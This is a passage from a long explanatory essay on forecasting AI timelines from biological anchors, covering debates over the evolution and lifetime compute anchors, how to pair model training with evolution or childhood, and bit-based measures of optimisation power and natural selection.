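The biological figure is the same in every row, but the dates differ by two decades. Forecasting a date requires predicting what researchers will learn, and evidence from worms or brains doesn't help with that.

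The 34-year figure in the top row is still useful, however. Yudkowsky himself insists that the hardware AI requires must fall as knowledge grows. If C only ever falls, it is highest for people who know nothing. Biology can't show how C falls with knowledge, but it may give an upper limit, provided that rerunning evolution would really work with that much computation.

The dialogue's main historical example is Moravec, who forecast that supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations a second by 2010. One did so in 2008, but no human-level AI followed. His forecast of computing power was accurate, but it didn't tell him when human-level AI would arrive. The example is a little unfair to the real Moravec. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Paul Christiano read him as expecting the large effects of AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, and Kokotajlo found that *Mind Children*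 forecast human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer forty years after the book. Another commenter, gwern, thought Moravec treated computing power as a prerequisite, so that research could start in earnest only once the machines existed. On that reading, Moravec would have expected some years to pass between the 2008 machine and human-level AI.

Yudkowsky's imagined Moravec argues that since evolution is stupid, people with as much computation as evolution needed should be able to work out how to arrange it. Yudkowsky replies that, if so, existing supercomputers should be better at matching the agility and eyesight of spiders. This is a good reply for 1988, when knowledge clearly lagged behind hardware. Karnofsky's list of conditions suggests he thinks machines have since become insect-like at around insect levels of computation, which would mean the lag lasted decades and was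 not permanent, though that is still long enough to ruin a forecast.

Cotra's model allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that the computation required would halve every two or three years. Yudkowsky objected that this treats future researchers as doing the same thing faster, when they are more likely to find something different to do, and he tested the assumption against past AI progress. Cannell, who rejected much of the dialogue, thought this was its best point. He argued that the most important discoveries change how quickly the required computation grows as problems get bigger. For example, a thief might discover that a worn bicycle lock clicks when a dial reaches the right digit. Each extra dial multiplies the work by ten for a thief who tries every combination, but adds only ten tries for one who listens for the clicks.

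Even the starting value of the curve may mean little. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that forecasters estimate how much computation AI would take with the methods of 2020, then reduce that estimate at a steady rate to account for better methods. Kosoy asked what the first number could refer to. If 2020's methods stop improving when given more computation, only an astronomical amount may be enough, or no amount at all. Xu had already admitted that the estimate might be as wrong as one expressed in the watts of 1950.

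In practice, forecasters fill in the unknown function with their own judgement. Cotra's spreadsheet gave her a median date of about 2050. Kokotajlo recalled in 2025 that he had changed each setting in the same spreadsheet to what he thought more correct, and got a median of around 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first and the settings afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, it had been the other way round, and that playing with the model had changed his mind. He may well be right, but the same biological quantities still led to two answers about twenty years apart because the two forecasters had different opinions about everything else.

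### Too high by how much?

Yudkowsky says that in 2006 he thought the 10^43 figure was ridiculously huge. He reasoned that people propose rerunning evolution when they have no idea how to design a mind. Since knowledge mostly accumulates and researchers favour methods that need the fewest resources, a less demanding method was bound to turn up, even though nobody could say which. He didn't foresee that gradient-based training would replace simulated evolution as the favourite route to AI.

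He gives more specific reasons for thinking that the figures from biology tend to be too high. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain relies on billions of them working at once, whereas a chip performs billions of steps one after another. A fast machine can always simulate a thousand simultaneous steps by doing them in turn, but a thousand slow machines can't in general simulate a thousand steps that each depend on the one before. Neurons are also noisy, and precise parts can simulate noisy ones more easily than the reverse. A good enough designer should therefore be able to match a brain with fewer operations than the brain uses.

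If the true requirement is very probably below 10^43, then 10^43 is a bad median, because a median should have half the probability on each side. Widening the range around 10^43 doesn't fix this. The argument is sound, and no prominent writer seems to dispute it. Karnofsky calls it perfectly reasonable to object to 10^43 as a median, and suspects that the anonymous forecaster of 2006 may have meant something like a soft upper bound. Cotra put about a 10% chance on a requirement above her evolution anchor, so the anchor was well above her median.

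Yudkowsky thought the argument also applied to Cotra's overall median of about 2050. That date rested mostly on the cost of training brain-sized networks by gradient descent, and better methods would be cheaper than that too. Cotra had already written that by the time one route to AI is affordable, somebody may have taken it or found a cheaper one, so the model's dates could well be too late. She kept them as rough central estimates because she thought other errors tended to make them too early.

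Anyone who in 1988 had applied the rule that biology's numbers are always too high would have wrongly told Moravec to expect AI *before* 2010, as Open Philanthropy's character points out in the dialogue. Yudkowsky, who as a young man owned a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005", admits that the criticism has some weight. He replies that he was talking about the least computation that could in principle be enough, not the computation that people would need with the knowledge they had. The distinction is fair, but it means that the direction of the error is predictable only for some figures. Moravec counted the computation needed to run a brain but left out the search needed to find one. A figure that covers a complete search, with a method known to work, is much more likely to be too high.

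### The concession

The imaginary Open Philanthropy argues that Yudkowsky can't call its estimate too high without claiming to know something about the true value. If its proposed method would probably work, the computation that method needs is a soft upper bound, and Yudkowsky can say that AI will probably need less. If the method might well fail, that figure is not an upper bound, but then he can't say that the estimate is predictably too high either.

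Yudkowsky replies, "There's some justice to that", and divides his claim in two. The first part is that people can learn very little from the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, about when AI will arrive. Separately, his own view of AI leads him to think that the estimated dates are too late. He still described the exchange this way four years later in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where his summary began "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He had said which way the estimate was wrong only because people who offer one with some humility are entitled to ask.

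Yudkowsky had one argument against the soft upper bound itself, that the method might not work however much computation it used. He suspected that a GPT-style language model, enlarged to the size Cotra had calculated for a human brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT would probably work, given decades of further invention. Models descended from GPT have since gone well past GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky. But their developers also changed how they trained them, so nobody has run the exact experiment that Yudkowsky described.

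That argument is weaker when applied to the evolution anchor than to language models. Nobody knew in 2021 whether a very large GPT would be intelligent, but variation and selection have produced intelligence at least once. The remaining doubts are whether a simulation of evolution would leave out something essential and whether the original success was a fluke. These are good reasons to call the ceiling soft, but they don't make the amount of computation evolution used irrelevant to it.

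### From a 10^43 method to a 10^30 one

An upper bound can be valid but too high to be useful. In the comments under Karnofsky's reply, a sceptical reader asked what important claim the 10^43 estimate could support. One defender calculated that a computer powered by about half the Sun's output, at a few billion operations per joule, would do roughly 10^43 operations in a year. The sceptic expected human-level AI long before anyone could build such a computer, and so thought no one would ever need to fall back on that much computation.

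Another defender answered with a thought experiment. Suppose governments agree to ban any training run more than ten times the size of the largest so far, and someone then proves that a run a hundred times the size of the largest would produce human-level AI. The proof should make people expect human-level AI sooner, even though the larger run is banned. If a hundred times is enough, ten times may also be enough, either now or after another decade or so of research.

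The sceptic thought that the example worked only because the factor was so small. Programmers often reduce the number of operations in an algorithm tenfold, but a reduction by a factor of 10^10 or more nearly always means that someone has switched to a different kind of algorithm, which makes the old operation count irrelevant. So a brute-force method that takes 10^43 operations is no better evidence about a cleverer method that takes 10^30 than a brute-force method that takes 10^70 is.

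One person replied that reductions on the scale of 10^40 to 10^30 operations are routine in the study of algorithms, and that the old and new methods often have strong similarities. They also proposed a general rule that if 10^43 operations would be enough and 10^23 would not, then without other evidence there is about a 50% chance that 10^33 would be enough. They defended this as a sensible starting guess for any unknown quantity between two known limits.

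A thief who guesses blindly at a bicycle lock may need 10^10 tries for ten dials and 10^20 for twenty, while a thief who can hear the clicks needs 100 and 200. Someone who knows only the blind thief's figures, and spreads their guesses evenly over the orders of magnitude, will give a 20% chance that 100 tries are enough for the ten-dial lock, but only about a 12% chance that 200 are enough for the twenty-dial lock. Their confidence falls by almost half, although the second lock is only twice as hard for a thief who listens. The sceptic is therefore right that the blind figure has very little to do with the real difficulty. But someone who has never heard of the clicks has to start somewhere, and the even spread honestly describes how little they know.

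The sceptic pointed out another gap in the defenders' case. A limit derived from a different algorithm, evolution, need not apply to neural networks. They could stop improving before they reach human level, however large they become, without contradicting anything about evolution. The limit applies to whichever working method needs the least computation, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the methods researchers are using. A forecaster who uses this limit to assign probability to next year's language models has assumed that they are on the way to a method that works.

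### A scale with evolution at one end

Near the end of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky suggests an alternative for people who insist on using biology. They can imagine a scale of computation, with the amount evolution used at the top and the amount needed to run a single brain at the bottom. In 1960, when researchers knew very little, someone with an unlimited computer might have had to run a vast evolutionary tournament among programs, using 10^43 operations. Gradient-based training finds good programs more efficiently, and he reckons it lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. Later discoveries should lower it further.

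This improves on a fixed anchor because it lets the forecaster see the effect of knowledge, but it is much less precise than it looks. The top of the scale is a total number of operations, while the bottom is the number a brain does per second, so someone has to decide how long the brain runs before both can go on one scale. At 10^15 FLOP per second, one day comes to about 10^20 FLOP and a 32-year upbringing to about 10^24. Ten orders of magnitude is therefore less than half the distance in the first case and more than half in the second. The scale also extends below one brain, since Yudkowsky's own idea of the limit is a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

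He calls the scale a clever argument for people who are going to make the mistake anyway, and warns them not to predict a date from how fast the requirement is falling. Researchers may already know of methods that outsiders haven't heard about, and clever arguments of this sort have never predicted timing well. But the top of his scale is meaningful only if 10^43 is roughly the amount of computation people who knew almost nothing would need to build AI, which is what defenders of the ceiling claim.

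His arguments do defeat the conclusion that AI will probably take about as much computation as evolution did. They don't count against the more modest conclusion that a design for human-level intelligence exists, and he relies on it himself when he cites the human brain as a reason to expect AI of that level eventually. The upper bound also holds, as long as a rerun of evolution would work and the estimate includes everything the rerun needs. It is mainly useful against people who make the opposite mistake of treating biology's figures as a minimum, and so put AI off to the next century. Whether AI will resemble what evolution produced is a separate matter, because two searches can use very different amounts of computation and still arrive at similar designs.

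## The case for pairing the processes differently

Defenders and critics of the ceiling both compare evolution to the training of a model. A third group thinks this pairing is wrong, because training a model may be more like a creature's education than like the evolution that produced the creature.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes starts with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI.) One procedure chooses moves based on what is on the screen, and another keeps editing the first so that it plays better. Natural selection edited brains in much the same way, by changing the genomes that built them. But a brain also learns throughout its life, so animals have two layers of learning where the Pac-Man program has one. The *outer search* is the process that designs a learner,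 and the *inner learning* is the learning that the learner then does.

In animals, evolution is the outer search and a lifetime's experience is the inner learning. AI development has three candidates for those two places. Researchers devise the network and its training procedure, the training run sets the weights, and the finished model can pick up a little more from whatever its user types. People have proposed three ways to match them:

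| Pairing | What corresponds to evolution | What corresponds to a lifetime's learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | The training run | What the finished model learns while in use |
| Training as childhood | Human research | The training run |
| Training as a mixture | Research and part of the training run | The rest of the training run |

### The same run against different anchors

According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the largest training run for which Epoch had published an estimate by September 2025 was that of Grok 4, a language model from xAI. Epoch's estimate was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Later runs are probably larger.

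| Yardstick | FLOP | Grok 4's training run by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One human upbringing, unadjusted | 10^24 | 500 times as much |
| Lifetime anchor, after Cotra's adjustments | 10^28 | A twentieth |
| Genome anchor | 10^33 | One part in two million |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | One part in 200 trillion |

The adjusted lifetime figure is the median from Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report. It is ten thousand times the unadjusted figure and ten times the 10^27 FLOP on which she first centred the estimate. The genome anchor comes closest to a mixture in her report. It assumes that the model has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and that the search is structured like evolution but guided by gradients.

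Someone who treats training as the equivalent of evolution would conclude from the table that AI has hardly started. If they treated it as the equivalent of childhood instead, and used the unadjusted figure, they would conclude that Grok 4 had 500 times the computation it needed, so its shortcomings must come from its methods or its data.

Cotra's anchors also assume the training methods of 2020, and better methods achieve more with the same compute. Astral Codex Ten reports a comparison by John Crox, based on Epoch's data, in which algorithms become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, five years of progress would make Grok 4's training run equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. This is above the lifetime anchor, even after Cotra's adjustments, but twelve orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Grok 4 has not had an effect close to that of the Industrial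 Revolution, which is some evidence that the lifetime anchor is too low for the current kind of training.

If evolution corresponds to research, the 10^41 FLOP applies to finding out what to train rather than to the training run. Ten thousand researchers whose brains each did 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years would do about 10^28 FLOP in total, so the evolution anchor is far too loose to be a useful limit on research.

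### Who writes the learning algorithm

Byrnes prefers a comparison in which the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, childhood to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the finished model. He opposes a forecast in which people run an automated search that does the real design work, so they have no idea how the resulting AI learns, and the AI is then intelligent without further help from the search. Evolution produced the brain in this way, and people can now answer hard questions without evolving further. Byrnes doesn't expect all of this to be true of human-level AI.

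Part of his evidence is historical. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of simulated bodies. People also wrote every well-known learning algorithm themselves, though those algorithms then found things nobody could have written down, such as how to recognise a truck in a photograph.

Byrnes explains this division of labour by how long each program takes to test and how complicated it is. An image classifier runs quickly, so a search can test it millions of times, and it is very complicated, because trucks come in so many shapes and colours. A learning algorithm can take weeks to test once on a supercomputer, but its principles are fairly simple, for example that something seen once is likely to turn up again.

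Slow tests would seriously hinder any attempt to rerun evolution. Each candidate would have to learn about the world from nothing before the search could score it, and Byrnes guesses that this would take at least weeks or months. Over the life of a project, the search might get a few dozen bits of feedback, which is enough to tune some settings but not to invent a new kind of learner. Programmers would instead do research themselves by inspecting each failure, forming a hypothesis and changing the code.

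He also expects a human-written learner to run faster than one found by a search that can only adjust a network's weights. Such a search has to build everything from the operations the network performs, which are mostly multiplications. A procedure for sorting a list, for example, may be orders of magnitude slower when built this way than when written in ordinary code.

Byrnes said the weakest point in his own case was that training might produce a model that already knows a great deal and can also keep learning without the training procedure. He doubted this for two reasons. A model that already knows what is in a textbook gains little from being able to learn from one, so training does less to make it a good learner. Developers would also have to solve the same hard problem twice, once in the training procedure they write and again inside the model.

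Language models have gone some way towards this anyway. If a user gives one a few examples of an unfamiliar task, it can often continue the pattern, although its weights don't change. Gradient-based training produced this ability, called *in-context learning*, as a by-product of predicting text, without any engineer writing the procedure for it. Byrnes conceded in an update that GPT-3 is a learning algorithm of sorts, but he didn't count it as an exception to the historical pattern because he thought it was the wrong sort for human-level AI. This reasoning is a little circular, since the pattern was supposed to be evidence about where human-level AI will come from. His stronger objection was that GPT-3 couldn't keep adding to its knowledge indefinitely, if only because there was a limit to how much text it could take in at once.

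### What dies with the animal

Pope (2023), an AI researcher, reaches a similar pairing by a different argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outpace the process that trained it, as human abilities outpaced evolution. Pope thinks the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks.

Pope argues that in most species, each generation performs billions of steps of learning, and everything it learned is lost when it dies. Only the genome passes to the next generation, and selection changes it very slightly. Humans also pass on some of what they learned, through culture. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of them, it still accumulates more than 100,000 updates for every one that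 evolution makes.

The calculation treats a whole generation of selection as one update, equal to about half a second of one person's experience. Pope thinks this is generous to evolution, because brains are probably better at learning. But selection acts on many genes at once, so the ratio could easily be wrong by a few orders of magnitude, though probably not by enough to put evolution ahead of culture.

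On this account, humans advanced rapidly because they got around a bottleneck that had wasted nearly everything brains learned. AI developers don't have that bottleneck. They put most of their computation into one large run and keep the weights. Pope doubted that all of OpenAI's tuning for GPT-4 used as much computation as the final run, whereas in evolution the inner learning used billions of times more than the outer search. Researchers have experimented with nested learning, but the inner loop hasn't always been worth the extra computation. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, and a later paper reported about the same performance with nearly all of that work removed.

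The argument also suggests one reason why the evolution anchor is so large. The anchor includes all the learning that was lost when animals died, and a process that keeps what it learns should need less computation. But most of the 10^41 FLOP comes from nematodes, which learn very little. Lost learning can therefore explain only a small part of the total, and Pope's argument doesn't show how much less than 10^41 FLOP is required.

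*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, calls his account of evolutionary history misleading and disputes the claim that animals lose everything they learn. Young songbirds copy the songs of adults, and chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching other chimpanzees. If animals have been passing on skills for millions of years without advancing as humans did, that ability alone can't explain the difference. How much humans could pass on, or whether each generation could build on the last, may have mattered more.

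AI developers discard more than the comparison with a single lifetime implies. Pope admits that they usually train each new model from scratch, but he replies that each leading model uses so much more computation than its predecessor that reusing the old work wouldn't save much. The researchers' knowledge, code and data do carry over. Although a single training run resembles a lifetime in Pope's sense, a succession of models looks more like human culture.

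*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes Byrnes's January 2025 attempt to keep the analogy without evolution. He imagines an intelligent designer, Ev, who sets up the first humans and then leaves them to carry on learning without supervision for 100,000 years. Ev corresponds to the researchers, as in Byrnes's earlier pairing. Today's models have much less opportunity to learn this way, because their weights normally stay fixed while people use them.

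### Ghosts and zebras

Several people who have built language models think that training is partly like evolution and partly like a childhood. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). *Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Karpathy's example of real evolution is a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. That is too soon to have learned by trial and error, so evolution must have built in most of the skill. Nobody knows how to run evolution for an AI, so developers use pretraining to reach a starting point from which other kinds of training can work. Karpathy thinks the resulting model is more like a ghost than an animal because it imitates people's writing.

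Patel objected that evolution doesn't really provide knowledge. A genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so evolution must provide something closer to a method for acquiring knowledge, whereas a pretrained model already contains many facts. Karpathy accepted much of this, but replied that pretraining gives a model both facts and internal procedures for solving problems and learning from its prompt, and that only the procedures resemble what evolution provides. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts, and would like to remove many of them while keeping the procedures.

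If training is paired with evolution, learning from the prompt has to be paired with what a person learns in childhood, and the two don't match very well. Karpathy compares the prompt to working memory, and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Patel calculated that one version of Llama 3, a model from Meta, stores 0.07 bits in its weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) it read in training, but 320 kilobytes for each token in its prompt, which is about 35 million times as much. The figures show how differently the two processes work, but they don't measure how much the model learns, because much of the storage may be redundant. A child also keeps a good deal of what it learned last year, while a model ordinarily loses what it stored from the prompt when the conversation ends.

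Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company SSI, considered both comparisons in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He said that pretraining "tries to play the role of both", but that there are large differences. In his view, a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes models make.

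Sutskever also thought that evolution might provide something pretraining doesn't. He recalled a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still talk well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose a pair of socks and made very bad financial decisions. Inherited emotions may help people judge how well they are doing long before they see the final result. A model might also learn to do this from text. Sutskever didn't rule that out, but said it wasn't obvious.

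Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the clearest version of the mixture in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Models train on trillions of words, far more than any person sees, so training can't be equivalent to childhood learning alone. A baby's brain also starts with its regions connected to particular inputs and outputs, while a model's weights start as random numbers, so training has to do some of what evolution did for the baby. Amodei places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

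This fits today's models better than either simple pairing. The models start with slightly more than their random weights suggest, because the researchers who designed the network did part of evolution's work too. By the end of training, the model contains facts that no genome does, such as the dates of Roman emperors. It can also learn from its prompt, using a method that no researcher wrote.

Treating training as a mixture of evolution and lifetime learning can explain almost anything. If training needs more data than a childhood provides, one can attribute the excess to the evolutionary part. Patel pressed Amodei on why companies build so many practice environments to teach a model particular pieces of software if the slow, wasteful stage produces a model that can learn quickly from its prompt. Amodei answered that the aim is to make the model general, not to teach it every skill. Earlier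 language models had generalised poorly when they trained on a narrow range of text, and much better once they trained on a broad sample of the internet. This is a reasonable account of what developers are doing, but it doesn't help us estimate how much computation they will need, because a point "between" a lifetime and evolution could be anywhere across seventeen orders of magnitude.

### The algorithm in the cortex

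In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes keeps his pairing but no longer expects language models to fit it. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts from random connections and runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. In his view, evolution supplied a fairly simple design for a learner, which people could in principle write themselves. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that can do what a cortex does. Byrnes takes this as proof that people have yet to find at least one very powerful learning algorithm.

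Some of the apparent conflict between this view and Amodei's description of babies is about what counts as starting knowledge. Byrnes allows that animals are born with impressive instincts, and that evolution settled which kinds of pattern a brain finds easily, but he denies that animals are born with a web of concepts about the world. The zebra is a good argument against treating animals as blank slates, but running after its mother doesn't require those concepts.

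He argues that language models learn differently from brains, because their abilities come almost entirely from imitating human text. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained without any grammatical sentences would not start producing them.

If a person's upbringing is the right comparison for this undiscovered algorithm, training it may take very little computation. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. Training Google's PaLM that year took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 400 times less than Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human upbringing. Byrnes also thinks that once such a system was doing anything impressive,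 making it superintelligent might take no more than 30 person-years of research.

These guesses depend on his opinions about what the brain computes, which the post doesn't defend in detail. It also doesn't argue for his belief that language models will never reach human level. If he is wrong, developers may get language models to that level by using far more computation than a brain does, and the amount a person's brain uses while growing up would be a poor guide to how much they need.

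Even if he is right, the low cost of training is little help in predicting the date, because somebody still has to discover the algorithm. The steady improvement of language models may not help either. In a note of July 2026, Byrnes argued that much of this improvement comes from their heavy use of data and computation, and wouldn't carry over to an AI that worked like a brain. He expects human-level AI in "probably 5–25 years", but adds "who knows really".

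## Whether optimisation can be measured in one unit

Two training runs that each use 10^24 FLOP may produce one fluent model and one useless one, so measuring how much a search achieved requires a unit for results.

Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible designs from worst to best, count those at least as good as the one the search found, and divide by the total. The smaller this share, the more the search achieved. The shares soon become absurdly small. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Yudkowsky therefore takes a logarithm:

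optimisation power in bits = −log2(share of possible designs at least as good as the one found)

A design in the top half scores 1 bit, one in the top quarter scores 2, and the best of 1,024 scores 10.

### Ten bits in eleven flights

Suppose a model aeroplane has ten parts and each part comes in two versions, one of which makes the plane fly a little further whatever the other parts are. There are 1,024 possible planes, and the best of them scores 10 bits.

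One hobbyist chooses every part by tossing a coin. If he builds 1,024 planes this way, there is a 63% chance that the best possible plane is among them. In general, the best of *n* random designs scores about log2 *n* bits, so he has to build twice as many planes for each further bit. A second hobbyist builds one plane, swaps one part at a time, and keeps whichever version flies further. She finds the best plane after 11 flights. With twenty parts instead of ten, she would need 21 flights and he would need about a million.

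Both hobbyists end up with the same plane and the same 10 bits, because bits measure the result. We can measure the effort in flights, hours or FLOP.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought this was a defect. One complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. A search that tries every possible design gets the highest possible score. Another reader compared a climber on a landscape with a single hill to one who must find the highest of many hills. The second climber seems more capable, but if the two landscapes are the same size, both summits are equally unlikely to be found at random, so both climbers get the same score. Yudkowsky replied that he was only counting outcomes. He said that how hard a space is to search depends on the searcher, since designs that are close together for a human engineer may be far apart for natural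 selection, which works on strings of DNA. He reserves "intelligence" for optimisation that is also efficient and works across many domains.

Dividing bits by effort gives a measure of efficiency. The part-swapper gains about 0.9 bits per flight, and the coin-tosser about 0.01. But the coin-tosser gained his first bit in about two flights, while going from nine bits to ten took another 512. So his efficiency on an easy problem would be a very bad guide to his efficiency on a hard one, and the same may be true of evolution.

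When one search produces another, it is also unclear which should get the credit. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers wrote the program once, but it searches for good moves afresh in every game. The chances of doing well in separate games multiply, so the bits add up, and a program that plays a hundred games accumulates a hundred times as many bits as in one, although nobody has improved it. Evolution likewise produced brains that go on solving problems for a lifetime. Whether those solutions count towards evolution's total depends on how one pairs evolution and learning, which the formula doesn't specify.

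### Five scores for one plane

The best plane scored 10 bits because every combination of parts was equally likely, only the best distance would do, and the design space contained nothing but those parts. Changing any of these assumptions changes the score:

| Assumption | Chance that a random plane does as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 planes are equally likely | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| The random planes come from someone who picks the better version of each part three times in four | 1 in 18 | 4.2 |
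| The random planes come from a box with three times as many of the worse versions | 1 in a million | 20 |
| Planes only have to clear the garden fence, and any plane with eight better parts does | 56 in 1,024 | 4.2 |
| The box also holds ten lead weights, any of which would keep the plane on the ground | 1 in a million | 20 |

The plane is the same in every row. In the last row, the hobbyist can double her score with no extra work, because she would never think of attaching a lead weight.

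These choices matter far more for evolution. An eye is extremely improbable as a random arrangement of atoms, far more probable as the product of random DNA in a working cell, and more probable still as a modification of an animal that already has a light-sensitive patch. Yudkowsky noticed that people tend to use their own abilities as the baseline. A solution that comes to mind without effort seems to need no optimisation, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress, since programs still couldn't match what any human finds obvious.

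The ranking also makes scores hard to compare when the searches have different objectives. If evolution and a training run both score 30 bits, each result is about one in a billion by its own standard. A sprinter and a chess player may each be the best in a town of a thousand people, which gives them about 10 bits each, but the equal scores don't show whether running that fast is as hard as playing that well.

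*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the optimiser does nothing. A score of 2 bits means that an outcome at least that good had a one in four chance by default. This helps in some cases, since a default that takes account of the surroundings will reflect that a taco is easy to find in Berkeley and hard to find in a desert. However, the commenter who used this example thought that working out the default was the entire problem. Estimating how unlikely a taco is in each place is most of what is needed to estimate how hard it is to get one.

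Another commenter objected that someone who fully understands how a search works won't be surprised by its result, so the search would seem to lose its optimisation power as soon as somebody understood it. The reply was that the formula measures how surprising the result would be *if there were no optimiser*, which doesn't change when people learn how the optimiser works. That is a good answer, but it requires a clear picture of the world without the optimiser, which is hard to specify for human research. The laboratory might be empty, or it might contain people who choose their experiments at random.

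### Counting how much better

A ranking also doesn't measure how much better one design is than another. Suppose three equally likely planes fly 0, 90 and 100 metres. The best plane scores log2 3, or about 1.6 bits, and would score the same if the second-best flew only 1 metre.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a version that uses distances. The score is based on the share of the benefit expected by default, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. A smaller share gives a higher score. The three planes fly 190 metres between them and the best contributes 100, so it scores 0.9 bits. If the runner-up flew only 1 metre, the best plane's score would fall to 0.01 bits, even though it would have won by more.

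The score also depends on the worst outcome, even when that outcome has no chance of happening and so shouldn't affect the score. For example, adding an imaginary plane that finishes 10,000 metres behind the starting line raises the winner's score from 0.9 to 1.6 bits. By the post's own definition, such an addition returns the score to what the plain ranking gives, although the post claims it can make the score as low as one likes.

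The review also considers a proposal by John Wentworth, who converts utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is) into probabilities, so that one more unit of utility makes an outcome twice as probable. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to bringing the world as close as possible to that distribution, with closeness measured in bits. The mathematics is correct, but the extra bits that one action has over another are just its extra units of utility. If utility is a distance, switching from metres to feet multiplies the bits for the same improvement by 3.3.

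This is because any score that averages over an action's possible outcomes, and rises exactly when expected utility rises, can only be utility on another scale. A useful measure has to lack one of those properties. The review ends without a replacement for the original formula.

A commenter suggested basing the default on simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes a state of the world. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone knows about them. But a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Hibbard (2008) found a similar problem in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which scores an agent on how well it does across many environments. The measure relies on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and Hibbard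 showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine.

### How fast selection can fill a genome

Population genetics has an unusually good default. Genomes change even without selection, because copying errors occur and because some variants spread by luck, and biologists have well-tested models of this process. They can therefore compare evolution with selection to evolution without it. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure the difference in bits:

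information = sum over outcomes of (probability with selection) × log2(probability with selection ÷ probability without it)

If selection fixes a particular letter at each of *n* places in the DNA where chance alone would have made all four letters equally likely, it has put 2*n* bits of information into the genome. Yudkowsky's formula gives the same number if every other choice of letters at those places would have been worse.

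A population can sustain only so much inequality in how many offspring its members leave. Hledík and colleagues measure this inequality as a "cost". If half the animals in each generation leave no offspring and the other half leave twice the average, the cost is exactly 1. They report that early work by Motoo Kimura (1961) and Robert Worden (1995) implied that the information gained per generation can't exceed this cost. Under that limit, a species that loses half its members to selection in every generation gains at most one bit per generation.

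David MacKay, in a 2003 textbook chapter called "Why have sex?", argued that this is roughly right for asexual species but far too low for sexual ones. In his model, a genome has *G* sites, each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number that are right. The better half of each generation survives. The maximum rates are roughly:

- asexual population: 1 bit per generation
- sexual population: √G bits per generation

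The difference comes from how much the offspring vary. Suppose there are 10,000 sites and the population has half of them right on average. An asexual child is a copy of its parent with a few mutations, most of them harmful, so picking the better children gains about one site. Sex shuffles the whole population's variants into new combinations, so the number of right sites typically varies by about 50 (half the square root of 10,000) either side of 5,000. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 40 sites in one generation. The sexual population can get nearly every site right within a few hundred generations, while the asexual one needs thousands. MacKay's model favours sex, because it shuffles every site independently and lets each contribute separately to fitness, whereas real parents pass on DNA in long blocks.

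Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × cost

*N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. This limit allows thousands of times more information than Kimura's and Worden's did because it accounts for luck. A new variant that starts as one copy in a population of 100 has a 1% chance of taking over by luck alone. If only its carrier breeds, the variant is certain to take over in one generation, which adds 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6. But if selection only slightly raises the variant's chance of taking over, it can gain up to 100 bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is less efficient because it controls the route the population takes as well as where it ends up.

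Hledík and colleagues give the example of a sexual population of 10,000 with a cost of selection of only 0.03. Its limit is 600 bits per generation, enough to fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They don't think this happened, because some selection was probably stronger and therefore less efficient, and because changing conditions can undo earlier adaptation.

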